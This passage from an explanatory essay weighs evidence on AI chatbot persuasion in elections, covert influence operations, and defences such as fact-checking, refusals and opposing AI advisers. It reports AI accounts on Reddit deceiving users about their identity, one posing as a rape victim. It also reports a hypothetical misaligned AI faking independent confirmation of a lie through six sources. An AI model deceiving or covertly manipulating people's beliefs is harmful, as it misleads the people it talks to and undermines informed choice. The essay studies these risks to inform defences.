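The chatbots in the midterms may also have been less persuasive than they could have been. CBS News reported that Vector Political trained its AI to deep canvass, but in the *Science* experiments, chatbots told to deep canvass persuaded people less than chatbots simply told to be persuasive. A consultant told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will help, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026)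 reports that some consider texts a limited and annoying tool however well a bot writes them.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, weighs the same conflict and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact and partly because Linch defines persuasion more broadly. That definition includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, which a 14-minute chat does not measure.

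In one test outside the laboratory, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts post on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did. In OpenAI's own test on the same kind of post, paid raters had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap may not mean that AI does better outside the laboratory.

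The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The university later said it would not publish the findings, which makes them hard to verify. The forum's users ask strangers to change their minds, so they already pay attention to arguments. The test is therefore better evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment than that it can persuade people who aren't paying attention.

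The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the largest chatbot experiments, still calls the real-world impact uncertain. That seems a fairer assessment of the midterms than Tadepalli's unqualified "no".

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies have also used AI for propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups, many of them from Russia, China and Iran, that used ChatGPT for covert influence operations. Its first report covered five operations and rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in category 2 has either spread to several platforms without leaving its original communities, or reached new communities on one platform. One in category 6 has provoked a policy response or a call for violence. Tadepalli notes that many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was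 replying.

In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues compared articles that a Russian-backed website published before and after it started using a language model. With the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI had therefore made the propaganda easier to produce. The survey measured what readers thought of the articles, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their political views.

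The known cases may not be typical. A company is more likely to catch a clumsy operation than a skilful one, and OpenAI can't detect an operation that runs an open model on its own computers. The first report also dates from 2024, when operations mainly used AI to write posts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. Nobody has measured whether those conversations worked.

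Tadepalli mentions another case, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, and he may well be right, but this is his impression, not a measurement.

### Assistants people already consult

All these campaigns had to interrupt people, whereas an assistant that people choose to consult already has their attention. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who had already asked ChatGPT for help with meals and job hunting, spent hours going through his ballot with it.

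Those figures imply that about 21% of adults use chatbots to look things up. If an assistant slanted its answers enough to move each of these users by 1 point, the average adult would move by 0.21 points. A 12.9-point effect on 1% of people would move the average by about 0.13 points. Both the slant and its effect on every user are doubtful, since there is no evidence that a leading assistant is deliberately slanted and many of these users never ask about politics.

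An assistant might still influence votes without anyone intending it. In 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that nobody had told to persuade. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in stated votes grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University suggested another possibility to NPR, that chatbots select information that fits how a person already leans. This would make voters more confident without changing their choice, so a study that counted only switched votes would miss the effect.

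Chatbots' mistakes can also lead to lost votes without changing anyone's opinion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that a nonprofit tested seven chatbots with real voters' questions in October 2026, and that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. The study did not measure how many votes were lost as a result. Anthropic, whose model Claude did badly, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a developer interface for part of the testing.

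Candidates are also trying to influence what AI assistants tell people. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a transit board race near Denver that chatbots did not recognise as real. One candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots would find them. This is harmless, but a better-funded campaign could use the same method to promote a misleading account of its opponent.

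Influence through assistants would be hard to observe, because the conversations are private and each person gets a different answer. Marketers have the same problem when they try to learn whether appearing in chatbot answers brings in customers. The analyst Kevin Indig ran 632 tests on four brands and found no reliable link between these appearances and later visits or searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Visibility Isn't A Sham* (2026). When he deliberately mismatched the dates, several false pairings correlated as strongly as the real ones. He concluded that an effect could exist but that he could not isolate it.

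Long relationships could make an assistant more influential. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A familiar chatbot might gain a similar advantage under Mercier's account of vigilance, because people sensibly give more trust to a source that has been right before.

### Close contests and important people

Small average effects can still decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, 2.1% of people changed their stated vote. If a chatbot had talked to 1% of Florida's voters and changed actual votes at the same rate, it would have won about 1,250 votes. At Chen and colleagues' prices, winning them would have cost $60,000 to $95,000.

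The example depends on people voting as they said they would, the effect lasting until election day, and the other side doing nothing. The campaign would also have had to know that Florida would be so close. A campaign that cannot predict this has to pay for the same effort in every state that might matter, and in most of them 1,250 votes would not change the result.

A persuader with one important target doesn't need a large audience. If a minister already relies on an assistant, the first two steps of the chain are unnecessary and averages over an audience are irrelevant. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies partly on this possibility, but the experiments provide almost no evidence on whether a chatbot could change a particular minister's mind about something she cares about.

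### What protects targets

The most common proposal is to label AI content. Only 27% of the 220 AI adverts the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by mid-October carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK, and most states don't require chatbots that text voters to identify themselves. More labels might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and others in which people who knew a message came from AI found it just as persuasive. In the online bookshop, too, warnings and "Sponsored" labels made more people notice the promotion without clearly reducing its effect. People may care more about whether a message seems true than about who wrote it.

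Training can help people recognise manipulation. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulative techniques, such as emotional language. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying the techniques than people who hadn't seen the videos. But recognising a technique in a test doesn't guarantee that someone will resist it. This training would also do little against a chatbot that persuades mainly by listing facts.

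The evidence for fact-checking is stronger. In experiments that Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published in 2021, fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain lowered belief in false claims by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But it is hard to get the right correction to the right person, because a fact-checker can answer a false advert that millions have seen but not a private conversation containing 37 claims.

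Developers can make their models refuse to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses on one subject may still comply on another. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, readily argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to.

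Slowing the AI down made it less persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so slowing chatbots might protect people from persuasion on any subject. A messaging platform could limit the length and speed of messages from automated accounts. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and it would make helpful chatbots more annoying to use.

A second adviser who argues the other side may be the most promising defence against persuasion by a trusted assistant. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. People who answered without help got 60% right. When two AI models argued for opposing answers and backed them with quotations from the story, people got 88% right. The experiment differed from most political arguments in that every question had a correct answer and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, which made lying harder.

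The second adviser also has to be independent of the first. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical case in which six other sources confirm a lie, but all six trace back to the same AI. Someone who consulted them would feel more certain of the lie without being any safer from it, because the six sources are really one.
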